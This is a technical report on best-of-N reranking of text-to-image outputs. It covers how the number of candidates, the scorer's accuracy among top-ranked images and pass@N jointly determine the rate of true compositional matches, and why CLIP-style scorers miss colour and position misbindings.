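# Best-of-N reranking of generated images: how the number of candidates changes the share of true compositional matches

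## What best-of-N reranking does with a compositional prompt

Best-of-N reranking gets a more accurate image from a text-to-image generator without changing the generator. A program sends the same prompt to the generator N times, each time with a different random seed, the number that sets the image's starting noise. The program then automatically scores how well each of the N images, called candidates, matches the prompt, and keeps the one with the highest score. This report calls the scoring method the picker, though the usual term in papers on search is "verifier". The procedure takes about N times as much computation as generating a single image, plus the scoring.

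Best-of-N reranking works because the seed affects whether an image matches its prompt. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try Again*, Karthik, Roth and colleagues (2023) found that Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator, often fails a prompt with one seed and satisfies it with another. No seed was much better than the others overall, as the average scores for ten seeds on an automatic measure of faithfulness ranged only from 77.9% to 78.5%. The best seed depended on the prompt, so the choice has to be made separately for each prompt.

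Image generators struggle with compositional prompts, which assign attributes, counts and relations to particular objects. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025), a survey of the problem, describes generators that make visually sophisticated images but still fail when they must satisfy several constraints at once, such as a count and a spatial relation. The prompts can be quite ordinary. *FineGRAIN* (2025), a study of named failure types, tests counting with prompts such as two red apples and three yellow bananas on a plate. Its prompts for colour binding include a red sheep driving a white car.

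### One prompt and sixteen candidates

*CoBind* (Chen, Caldwell and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere" to list what can go wrong: the generator may leave out an object, put a colour on the wrong object, or draw both objects but reverse their positions. *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025) adds the case in which two objects fuse into a hybrid. Sixteen candidates for this prompt might divide as follows (the counts are invented).

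| What the image shows | Candidates | Red, blue, cube and sphere all present? |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube left of a blue sphere | 5 | Yes |
| Blue cube left of a red sphere | 4 | Yes |
| Red cube right of a blue sphere | 3 | Yes |
| Red cube alone | 3 | No |
| One object, part cube and part sphere | 1 | Only as a blend |

The five images in the top row are true matches, which means people judge that they satisfy the whole prompt. The seven with swapped colours or reversed positions are misbindings, because they contain the requested elements but combine them wrongly. Two cubes instead of one would be a wrong count, which many sources treat separately. The other four images have more obvious errors.

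A random choice gives a true match 5 times in 16, or 31% of the time. A picker that reliably detects the prompt's elements, but not whether they are combined correctly, would rule out the last four images and have to choose at random among the remaining twelve. It would succeed 5 times in 12, or 42% of the time. All of this gain comes from discarding images with missing or merged objects. Drawing 1,600 candidates in the same proportions would not raise the picker's success rate, because it would still be choosing at random among 500 true matches and 700 misbindings. A picker that always finds a true match when there is one would succeed every time with either set.

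Real pickers fall somewhere between the blind one and the perfect one. CLIPScore measures how close the image and the prompt are in the representation space of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. VQAScore is the probability that a model that answers questions about images says "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. A VLM judge is a vision-language model, which takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Its answers to one or more questions about the image serve as a score or a verdict. *GenAI-Bench* (2024), a large collection of human ratings for compositional prompts, describes CLIPScore as working like a "bag of words", which puts it near the blind end.

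*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve scores with human ratings of 2,400 images and found that none was best for every type of prompt. It also found that scores built on question answering, including VQAScore, cluster near the top of their scale, often close to 1.0. This may be harmless when rejecting bad images, but best-of-N depends on the order of the few highest-scoring candidates, where such a score has the least room to separate a true match from a misbinding.

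### Match rate, pass@N and the gap between them

The match rate is the share of prompts for which the selected image is a true match. A perfect picker's match rate is called pass@N and equals the share of prompts with at least one correct image among the N candidates. The gap between a picker's match rate and pass@N is the share of prompts for which the generator produced a correct image but the picker chose an incorrect one.

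In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 398 prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions, and counted an image as correct only when two automatic judges both passed it. A single image was correct for 41.2% of the prompts. With sixteen candidates per prompt, selection by CLIPScore raised this to 47.2%, selection by a VLM to 58.8%, and perfect selection to 75.6%. The VLM thus achieved about half of the possible improvement, and CLIPScore about a sixth. Because the judges were automatic, these percentages only approximate the match rates that people would find.

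The gap depends on the ratio of true matches to misbindings among images that score above a chosen level near the top of the picker's scale. For the blind picker in the example, this ratio is 5 to 7 at every level. A picker that can partly distinguish correct bindings from misbindings has a higher ratio near the top of its scale than lower down.

Increasing N changes which part of the generator's mix of good and bad images the winner comes from, but not the mix itself. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026), which compares generators before and after reinforcement learning, describes the general effect: as N grows, best-of-N places more weight on the upper tail of the score distribution. The picker gives the best of four candidates a fairly high score and the best of a thousand an extreme one. At large N, the result therefore depends on which images get extreme scores, and the score's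 average accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to that. The next section gives the formulas.

### Continued gain, plateau and reversal

Reranking selects an extra candidate only if it scores higher than all the earlier ones. The new selection may replace a wrong image with a true match, replace a true match with a wrong image, or leave the result unchanged because both images match or both fail. Over many prompts, the match rate rises if these replacements gain more matches than they lose.

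If true matches keep their advantage up to the highest scores, the match rate keeps rising until pass@N stops rising. If the two sorts of replacement balance out, the match rate plateaus. If misbindings hold the very highest scores, the match rate rises while the picker is still weeding out images with missing objects, then falls. This is overoptimization, in which selection is so strong that the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

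Results can plateau because the picker misses correct images or because the generator doesn't produce them, and pass@N helps to tell these causes apart. In Bhatnagar's study, doubling the number of candidates from 16 to 32 raised the VLM picker's result only from 58.8% to 60.3%. Sixteen candidates already contained a correct image for 75.6% of the prompts, so a lack of correct images was not the main problem, and a better picker would have found more of them. On the prompts that asked for a position, though, people who looked through up to eight candidates found a correct one for only 52%. Much of the trouble there lay with the generator, since no picker could have chosen a correct image from those candidates for the other 48%.

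The picker's own score cannot show which of these outcomes has occurred, because adding a candidate can raise the highest score in a set or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Suppose the third image for the cube prompt is a true match with a score of 0.81, and the eleventh has its colours swapped but scores 0.84. Going from N = 10 to N = 11 then replaces the right image with a wrong one that has a higher score. The average winning score rises with N whether the match rate is climbing, flat or falling, so the rise is not evidence about the images.

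### Why the judge must differ from the picker

Evidence that the chosen image is correct has to come from a separate judge, a person or model that checks the image after it is picked. If the same model picks and judges, the chosen image is always the best candidate by the standard used to judge it. An image with swapped colours that scored high when it was picked will score high again when it is judged, so the error never shows up in the results.

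A judge that is a different model of the same kind as the picker may still miss the picker's mistakes. Bhatnagar had one 8-billion-parameter VLM pick the best of sixteen images and an 8-billion-parameter VLM from another family judge the choice. The judge gave false passes to 34.7% of the picks that people labelled wrong, compared with 18.8% of the wrong images in a comparison group that no picker had selected. Bhatnagar's explanation is that a VLM had chosen each pick over fifteen other images, so the remaining mistakes tended to be ones that VLMs overlook. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because the unselected images came from a version of the generator after reinforcement learning, whose mistakes may differ in other ways. Still, two further VLM judges passed the wrong picks in much the same way, so the result is unlikely to be peculiar to one model. It is safer to use human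 judges or an automatic judge that works on a different principle from the picker.

The same caution applies to score thresholds. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate What You SHIP*, studied a search that draws candidates one at a time and releases the first whose score clears a threshold, or nothing if none does. They set the threshold on a pool of individual images, then let the search draw more candidates. As the limit rose from 4 candidates to 16, the average loss of the released images, which a second VLM scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.234 through 0.278 to 0.310. In a human audit, 38% of images released under such a threshold had at least one unmet requirement.

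The rising loss does not show a reversal in the sense above. With more attempts, difficult prompts that would have yielded no image begin to yield one, and these lower the average even if no single prompt fares worse. Yin and colleagues name this change in the mix of prompts as one of two mechanisms; the other is selection within each prompt. Their check with one image per prompt also shows that the size of the effect depends on how the threshold is set. The result does establish that an error rate measured on single images need not hold for the image that a search returns.

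### From the first DALL-E to selection for faithfulness

Reranking with CLIP goes back to the first DALL-E. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) generated 512 images per caption by default and ranked them with CLIP. They credited a similar step in a 2019 image model. In its public announcement, *DALL·E* (2021), OpenAI showed the top 32 of 512 images for each caption and said the procedure could have "a dramatic impact on sample quality".

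The measurements of DALL-E are better evidence that reranking improves image quality than that it improves composition. On captions from MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, two scores of image quality improved as the number of candidates grew to 32, with diminishing returns after that. Both scores, the Fréchet Inception Distance and the Inception Score, assess realism and variety but ignore the prompt. Human voters found that DALL-E's image matched the caption better than an older model's in 93.3% of comparisons. However, only DALL-E used reranking, and nobody measured how much of the difference came from reranking rather than from the generator itself.

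DALL-E made visible binding errors. When asked for a baby hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, it sometimes drew both animals in sweaters. OpenAI reported that with more objects in the prompt, DALL-E tended to confuse which colour went with which object, and the success rate fell sharply. CLIP had already selected the displayed images, 32 from 512 candidates, so reranking a large pool evidently did not eliminate these errors.

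Two years later, Karthik and colleagues selected images for faithfulness to the prompt. They collected 1,011 prompts, generated ten images for each, and tested two selection methods, TIFA and ImageReward. TIFA uses a language model to write questions about the prompt, then scores each image by the share that a question-answering model answers correctly from it. ImageReward is a model trained on 137,000 human preference scores. To avoid the circularity described above, they evaluated each method's choices with the other method.

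On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average TIFA score rose from 71.6% without selection to 80.8% when ImageReward selected the image, but only to 72.9% when CLIPScore did. Most of DALL-E's successors could presumably have gained more from their spare candidates by using a different score to select among them. With two candidates, version 1.4 reached the level of the newer version 2.1, and further candidates, up to ten, brought smaller and smaller gains. TIFA scores average partial credit, so 80.8% is not the share of images that fully match their prompts. If the prompt asks for a red cube and a blue sphere, an image of a blue cube and a red sphere can pass several of TIFA's questions despite having the colors swapped.

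In the same study, 68 volunteers also made 5,093 choices between pairs of images, picking the more faithful one each time. They preferred reranked images to those from three methods that alter the generation process, in some pairings by three to one. They chose ImageReward's selections about one and a half times as often as TIFA's, which is early evidence from people that the selection method matters. The volunteers did not compare reranked images with plain, unselected ones from Stable Diffusion, or mark images as right or wrong. Selecting from ten candidates still left errors in exact spatial relations and counting, which Karthik and colleagues attribute to the underlying generator.

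## How the number of candidates changes the odds of a true match

For a given prompt, the match rate after selection depends only on how often the generator gets the prompt right and what scores the picker gives to right and wrong images. A short calculation from these gives the match rate for any N.

### The selection formula

For a single prompt, let p be the base rate, the chance that one candidate is a true match. Let f₁(s) be the density of scores among matches, which is the relative frequency of each score s, and let f₀(s) be the density among all errors. F(s) is the share of all candidates that score below s. We assume for now that no two candidates have the same score.

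A given candidate wins with score s, and is a match, if it is a match in the first place (probability p), scores s (density f₁(s)), and beats the other N − 1 candidates (probability F(s)^(N−1), since the seeds are independent). Any of the N candidates could be the one that does this, which multiplies the result by N. Adding up over all scores gives

match rate = p ∫ N F(s)^(N−1) f₁(s) ds.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and a version for tied scores. The paper is about language models and software agents, but the derivation doesn't depend on what the candidates are, so the formula also holds for images.

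The formula is easier to read in terms of rank. Let u be the share of the generator's images that a given image outscores, and m(u) the share of matches among images at that rank. The match rate is the integral of N u^(N−1) m(u) for u from 0 to 1. With N = 1, every rank counts equally and the result is p. As N grows, higher-ranked images count more. On average, the winner outscores 80% of the generator's images at N = 4, 94% at N = 16 and 99.6% at N = 256. Images in the top 1% make up 4% of the winners at N = 4, 15% at N = 16 and 92% at N = 256.

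Among images with score s, the odds of a match to an error are

p f₁(s) / ((1 − p) f₀(s)).

The odds that a candidate with score s is a true match are the odds before scoring, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio f₁(s)/f₀(s), which measures how much more common that score is among matches than among errors. These odds don't depend on N, the number of candidates the generator draws. As N grows very large, the match rate among selected images approaches the share of candidates at the very top of the score range that are true matches, as Iyengar also proves.

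### Three groups of scores

Suppose a picker gives only three scores. It gives 2% of the images the high score, and 25% of these are matches. This high group might consist mostly of vivid, well-composed images with the colours swapped. Another 30% of the images get the middle score, and 80% of these are matches. The remaining 68% get the low score, and 22.8% of these are matches. Overall, 40% of the images are matches.

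The winner comes from the low group only if all N candidates are low, which has probability 0.68^N. It comes from the high group if at least one candidate is high, with probability 1 − 0.98^N. Otherwise it comes from the middle. With ties broken at random, the winner is a match as often as its group's average, so

match rate = 0.25 (1 − 0.98^N) + 0.80 (0.98^N − 0.68^N) + 0.228 (0.68^N).

For N = 4, the three terms are 0.019, 0.567 and 0.049, which add up to 0.635. The table gives the result for other values of N. For the winning score, a low score counts as 0, a middle score as 1 and a high score as 2.

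| N | Winner from the high group | Match rate | Odds of match to error | Average winning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 8% | 64% | 1.74 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 15% | 69% | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 16 | 28% | 65% | 1.83 | 1.27 |
| 64 | 73% | 40% | 0.67 | 1.73 |
| 256 | 99% | 25% | 0.34 | 1.99 |

Best-of-8 gives the highest match rate. Up to that point, extra candidates mostly replace low-scoring winners with middle-scoring ones, which raises the match rate. By N = 8, only 5% of winners are still low-scoring, so replacing them can add little more. Each further candidate also has a 2% chance of landing in the high group and displacing a middle-scoring image, which lowers the match rate. With 64 candidates, the match rate is back to that of a single random image. With 256, it is clearly lower than that, though the average score has risen at every step.

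The rest of the curve hangs on the composition of that top 2%. Leave the other two groups as they are and change only the share of matches in the high group:

| N | High group 25% matches | High group 80% matches | High group 95% matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 41% | 41% |
| 4 | 64% | 68% | 69% |
| 8 | 69% | 77% | 80% |
| 16 | 65% | 80% | 84% |
| 64 | 40% | 80% | 91% |
| 256 | 25% | 80% | 95% |

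If 80% of the top-scoring images are true matches, the same share as among middle-scoring images, the match rate levels off at 80%, but if the top share is 95%, the rate keeps climbing. The largest gap between the three pickers grows from five percentage points at N = 4 to 70 at N = 256, so an experiment with only four candidates would need many prompts to tell them apart.

### Why average accuracy is a poor guide to large N

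A picker is usually evaluated by how well its scores agree with human labels over a whole set of images. One common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn match outscores a randomly drawn error, counting a tie as half. The picker that ends at 25% has an AUROC of 0.74, well above the 0.5 expected from random scores.

Another picker can have the same AUROC and never reverse. If the scores of matches and errors both follow normal curves of equal width, with the matches' curve 0.9 standard deviations higher, AUROC is also 0.74, but the likelihood ratio keeps growing with the score and the match rate climbs towards 100%. If the errors' curve is then made a fifth wider, AUROC falls only to 0.72, but the likelihood ratio peaks somewhere around the top 1% of images and then falls towards zero, so the match rate must eventually fall to zero too. This may take a very large number of candidates.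 With a base rate of 40%, this last picker still has a match rate above 60% at 1,000 candidates, and anyone measuring it would report a plateau. The limit of the formula shows whether the match rate rises or falls at large N, but the size of the bad group at the top determines whether anyone will use enough candidates to see it.

Measurements on real images also show that a score that is more accurate on average can be less accurate among the top-ranked images. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, collected three human labels for each of 27,500 images, 50 per prompt, and compared several scores with them. On prompts that asked for a number of objects, ImageReward had a higher AUROC than CLIP (0.657 against 0.595) and a better rank correlation. Among the five highest-scoring images per prompt, CLIP had a slightly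 higher average precision (a measure of how many of the top images are good, weighted towards the first ranks), at 0.622 against 0.611. On a mixed set of prompts, ImageReward also had a higher AUROC than PickScore, another score trained on human preferences, but did worse among the top five.

These gaps are small and might not hold for a new set of prompts. For every score tested, precision was higher on average in the top 5 of the 50 images per prompt than in the top 25, which is encouraging for best-of-N. However, 50 images per prompt provide little evidence about the top 1%, which is the part that matters at N = 256. Kim and colleagues show some selections from 16, 64 and 256 images in which the picks of one weak score, BLIP-2, get visibly worse as the number of candidates grows, but a few examples can't establish how often this happens.

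### How many times the curve can turn

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, name four possible shapes for true quality as N grows: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. They compare the second shape to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. Likewise, the candidate with the highest score tends to be one the picker has overrated. Immediate decline happens when the picker scores errors above matches throughout its range, and human ratings have identified prompts where it does.

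Under their theorem, true quality has at most one turning point as N grows, and they use this in a method for finding the best N. The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. It fails in the three-group example if one image in every thousand is moved from the low group to above all the others, and every moved image is a match. The match rate then rises to 69% at N = 8, falls to 38% at N = 128, and climbs again to 72% at N = 1,000. A single turning point is guaranteed when the share of matches changes direction only once as the score rises. That may well be typical, but it's an assumption about the picker, and a drop at moderate N doesn't prove that the rate will keep dropping.

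### What the generator can supply

Pass@N, the limit that the generator sets for every picker, is easy to compute for a single prompt. If one candidate is a match with probability p, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

In the three-group example, pass@16 is above 99.9%, so essentially every failure happens because the picker chooses a wrong image when a correct one is available. On a hard prompt with p = 0.02, however, even a perfect picker succeeds only 28% of the time with 16 candidates and 73% with 64, and it takes 149 candidates to reach 95%.

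The 28% is the same as in the first table because any kind of image that makes up 2% of the generator's output appears in 28% of sets of sixteen, whether it is a rare success or a rare error that the picker scores highly. Raising N to find a rare match therefore also produces equally rare errors more often. Whether the extra candidates help depends on whether the picker scores the match or the error higher.

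Some prompts are so hard that sampling is barely practical. Bhatnagar found 20 prompts that a generator trained with reinforcement learning could solve, according to automatic judges, but that the original generator failed in all 128 tries. If each try had a 2% chance of success, all 128 would fail only about 8% of the time, so the original generator's success rates on most of these prompts were probably below 2%. Given 1,024 tries, it solved half of the 20 prompts.

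Pass@N for a whole benchmark is the average of the prompts' individual pass@N values, and it is lower than the value the formula gives for the average p. Extra tries add little on easy prompts, which already succeed, or on the hardest ones. In Iyengar's sample of 128 math problems, the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds on 27% of tries on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the problems.

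Success rates vary at least as much across image prompts. In Kim and colleagues' labelled data, which had ten prompts of each type, people accepted 91% of the images for prompts about colours, 14% for spatial prompts and 0.4% for prompts that asked for written text. Sixteen candidates are more than enough for most of the colour prompts. Even if every text prompt had the same 0.4% success rate, sixteen candidates would include a correct image only about 6% of the time.

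### What an average over prompts can hide

Averaging can also conceal a reversal. If 80% of a benchmark's prompts behave like the steady gainer in the second table and 20% like the picker that reverses, the average match rate is 78% at N = 8, 80% at 16, and 81% at both 64 and 256. The average appears to rise and level off, but on one prompt in five the match rate has fallen from 69% to 25%. A user who mostly writes that sort of prompt would do much better with eight candidates than with 256, even though the published average is higher at 256.

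The remedy is to draw separate curves for separate types of prompt, or for individual prompts where there are enough labelled images. This doesn't require new images for each N. *V-STaR* (2024), a method for training language models to check their own solutions, includes a formula for computing the whole curve from one fixed pool. It sorts the pool by score and counts, for each candidate, the subsets of size N in which that candidate scores highest. In a pool of four with N = 2, the top candidate scores highest in three of the six possible pairs, the second in two, the third in one and the last in none. Weighting each candidate's correctness by its share of the subsets gives the expected match rate without random resampling. Bhatnagar computes best-of-N for images in the same way, from 32 images per prompt.

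At the right-hand end of such a curve, where N equals the size of the pool, each prompt contributes only its top-scoring image, so a few labelling mistakes among those images can bend the curve. Extending the curve past the size of the pool requires assumptions about scores nobody has observed.

Pooling images from different prompts causes a similar problem when people evaluate the picker. Some of its measured accuracy comes from giving higher scores to easy prompts, which doesn't help in best-of-N because all the candidates come from the same prompt. For one scorer of software fixes, Iyengar measured an AUROC of 0.79 with all tasks pooled and 0.75 within tasks.

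### Distance from the base distribution

Research on language models usually plots quality against how far selection has moved the output away from what the generator would produce on its own, instead of against N. The standard measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely an output has become. In terms of rank, selection changes a uniform density of 1 into N u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that quantity over the winners gives

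KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

with natural logarithms. The divergence is 0.64 at N = 4, 1.84 at 16, 4.55 at 256 and about 10 at 60,000. It grows roughly with the logarithm of N, so each doubling of the candidates buys about the same further shift and costs twice as much as the last one.

This expression is exact only when ties never occur. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that in general it is an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better output certain, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. Ties have the same effect in the three-group example. The true divergence at N = 16 is 1.35 instead of 1.84, and it can never exceed log 50, or 3.91, because selection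 can at most confine the output to the top 2% of images. Pickers such as VQAScore, whose scores bunch up near the maximum, may therefore select less strongly than N suggests. Beirami and colleagues note that a later proof by Youssef Mroueh extends the bound to continuous outputs, including those of diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion.

### The curve of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

The best-known measurement of overoptimization uses this scale. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had language models answer instructions and picked the best of n answers with a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that true quality followed

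R(d) = d (α − β d),

where R is the gain over a single unselected answer, and α and β are constants fitted to the picker. The gain rises at first almost in proportion to d, peaks at d = α/(2β), and is back at zero at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it with up to 60,000 candidates, and the prediction held. Bigger reward models had larger peaks and milder declines. A bigger answering model gained less from selection, as it started from a higher level, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence. At least in this setting, the best n seems to depend more on the picker than on the generator.

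The "true quality" in these experiments was the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, used because human labels would have cost too much. The same model labelled the comparisons used to train the smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, that picked among the candidates. The results therefore can't reveal any mistakes the larger model shares with human raters, or any gap between its scores and what people want. The experiments used only text and measured quality as a continuous score.

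A match rate can't follow the Gao curve indefinitely, because the curve falls without limit and a match rate can't drop below zero. Their shapes can also differ considerably before that point. If the Gao curve peaked at N = 8, as the three-group example does, it would return to its starting level at about N = 335, while the example returns to its starting level at N = 64. The selection formula allows both slow and fast declines, and the Gao curve describes the decline found with one family of text scorers.

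Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied the effect of the picker's training data. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and let them pick from up to 8,192 answers. Again a larger reward model, here with 70 billion parameters, stood in for people. The highest true gain that each picker reached, at its best N, grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, either the data or the divergence caps the gain, whichever limit is lower, so extra candidates soon stop helping a picker trained on few comparisons. Nobody has fitted the same law to image pickers. If a similar law holds for them, collecting more human preferences will raise the N at which overoptimization begins, but slowly.

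### Pickers that accept or reject

Some systems use a picker as a gate. A VLM answers yes or no, and the program returns any image that passes, or nothing if none does. Let τ be the share of matches that the picker accepts and φ the share of errors that it accepts. One candidate passes with probability q = τp + φ(1 − p), and Iyengar shows that the chance of returning a match is

(τp / q) × (1 − (1 − q)^N).

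N appears only in the second factor, the chance that at least one candidate passes. It never falls with more candidates, so on a single prompt, the chance that this kind of selection returns a match rises toward a ceiling of τp/q, the share of accepted images that are matches. For a picker that accepts 90% of matches and 20% of errors, the ceiling is 82% on a prompt with a base rate of 50%. On a prompt with a base rate of 2%, it's 8%, even though pass@N would approach 100% as N grows.

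With few candidates, the ceiling hardly matters. Iyengar proves that false acceptances lower the share of true matches by at most N times φ, compared with a picker that accepts the same matches but no errors. If φ is 1%, the loss is at most four percentage points with four candidates. Adding more judges to a vote does not reliably raise the ceiling. In one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight language-model judges, and a majority vote makes such errors more certain to pass.

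Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling for computer programs. They used a benchmark's ordinary tests to pick programs and a much larger set of tests to check whether those programs were correct. Weaker language models produced more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the larger set. For several of these models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try, so no number of attempts would have let them match it. An image generator weak at binding faces the same limit if its accepted images are right less often than a better generator's first attempt.

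Stroebl and colleagues then penalized wrong answers. A correct program earned one point, a wrong one that passed lost four, and returning nothing scored zero. The best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with no penalty for computation. Later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong, which is the same change in the mix that Yin and colleagues described for images. The experiments of Stroebl and colleagues cover only code, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic above and applies to any generator and any gate that lets some errors through.

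### When best-of-N makes good use of a picker

Another rule might do better with the same candidates and scores. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compared best-of-N with the best that any method could guarantee. Their bound on its shortfall has two parts. One shrinks as N grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows with N and equals √(N ε²), where ε² is the picker's average squared error on ordinary, unselected candidates. The best N balances these two parts.

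The part of the bound that grows with N explains how a picker with a small average error can still fail badly. In the three-group example, the errors in the high group make up 1.5% of all images. If the picker scores each of them too high by 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, they add only 0.015 to ε². Yet √(N × 0.015) reaches 1, the full length of the scale, at about N = 67. The bound leaves out constant factors, so its close agreement with the table is partly luck. The bound also describes a worst case. Huang and colleagues prove that some pickers do this badly, but a picker whose mistakes lie elsewhere in its score range can do far better.

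Whether a well-chosen N is good enough depends on coverage, which measures how much more likely the desired outputs would have to become. In general, best-of-N can fall short of the best possible guarantee even with the ideal N, because N determines both how many candidates to look at and how far to trust the picker. A yes-or-no target is a favourable case, because drawing only from the true matches makes each of them 1/p times as likely as before, and no rare output needs a much bigger boost. For such a target, the results of Huang and colleagues imply that best-of-N comes within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee when N is around 1/p times a logarithm of the picker's accuracy. Harder prompts therefore need more candidates, and choosing the right number requires knowing p and ε for the prompt, which users rarely do.

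Their own method separates the two jobs. The user sets how much it holds back from the highest scores, and its guarantee doesn't worsen as N grows. In their tests on language models, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose and then fell under best-of-N but held steady under the new method.

Evidence from other kinds of models is more limited. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. It reports that as N grows, selection increasingly favours candidates whose predicted scores are too high. Choosing a candidate at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, helped only modestly at N = 75, and no single degree of randomness worked best throughout.

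## How CLIPScore, VQAScore and VLM judges score an image, and which misbindings they miss

How a picker computes its score affects whether true matches or misbindings score highest. CLIPScore encodes the image and the prompt separately, then compares the two embeddings. VQAScore and VLM judges process the image and the text together, which makes them much better at detecting swapped colours and positions, though still far from reliable.

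### CLIPScore compares two vectors

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed the score to grade captions written for photographs. CLIP consists of two separate networks. One cuts an image into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and turns it into a single vector of 512 numbers. The other turns a text into a vector of the same length. With v for the image vector and c for the text vector,

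CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0),

where cos(c, v) is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine, and their values ran from about 0 to about 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 stretches the scores over the range from 0 to 1.

The stretching doesn't affect best-of-N, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change their order. The prompt's vector is also the same for all the candidates, so the winner is the image whose vector makes the smallest angle with it. Scoring takes very little compute. In 2021, one consumer graphics card scored about 4,000 image-text pairs a minute.

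One of the original tests of CLIPScore replaced a single noun in a correct caption, for example "motorcycle" with "bicycle". CLIPScore ranked the true caption above the altered one 87% of the time. This doesn't show whether it detects misbinding, because the swap changes which object the caption names. A red cube with a blue sphere and a blue cube with a red sphere contain the same colours and shapes, and differ only in which colour belongs to which shape.

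### Why contrastive training teaches little about binding

CLIP learned from 400 million image-caption pairs by contrastive training. Each step computes the similarity of every image in a batch to every caption, then adjusts the image and text encoders so that true pairs score higher than mismatched ones. A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere might share its batch with captions about a beach, a wedding and a bus, so detecting a cube is enough to find the right caption. The colour of each object would matter only if the batch also held a caption with the colours swapped, and captions collected from the web rarely provide one.

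In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation by scrambling the words of the captions in two standard photo collections. Most of the models they tested, including CLIP, matched images to scrambled captions almost as well as to the originals. Contrastive training rewards this matching, so a model can get most of the reward without encoding word order.

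They then wrote tests that a model can't pass without using word order. The model had to choose between a photograph's correct caption, such as "the crouched cat and the open door", and the same caption with its two adjectives swapped. CLIP chose correctly in 62% of 28,748 such cases, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 63% on tests of relations, such as choosing between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse".

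The same paper also fine-tuned CLIP on batches that included captions with swapped words and similar-looking images. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on relations but only from 62% to 71% on attributes. The improvement supports the idea that the training task was at fault, since the network's architecture had not changed. The result is less encouraging for reranking, because colour swaps are attribute errors and accuracy on attributes improved less.

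These tests measure whether a model can pick the right caption for a fixed image, whereas reranking involves picking the right image for a fixed caption. Suppose the text network gave exactly the same vector to "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere", and the picker had to choose between two images, one matching each prompt. The same image would score higher for both prompts, so the picker would be right about one and wrong about the other, however good the image network was.

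### Winoground and the choice between two images

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, tested both directions. Four experts put together 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. Captions C₀ and C₁ describe images I₀ and I₁, and s(C, I) is a model's score for a pair. An example counts towards

- the text score if s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁), so that each image gets its own caption;
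- the image score if s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀), so that each caption gets its own image;
- the group score if all four inequalities hold.

The image score is the closest to reranking. CLIP reached 10.5% on it, compared with 88.5% for people and 25% expected from random scores. CLIP's text score was higher, at 30.75%, and its group score was 8%.

The argument about identical text vectors explains why the result is so far below chance. With random scores, the two choices are independent, and both are right a quarter of the time. A scorer that ignores word order always gets exactly one of the two choices right, so its image score is zero. CLIP is close to this. Even if it got one choice right in every example it failed, it would have picked the correct image only 55% of the time.

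Candidates for one prompt often look alike. Winoground contains a small group of examples in which the two images are similar because they come from the same photo series, and CLIP's image score on this group was zero. Thrush and colleagues suggest that image encoders may be too weak to tell such similar pictures apart, in which case the same picture gets the higher score whatever the caption.

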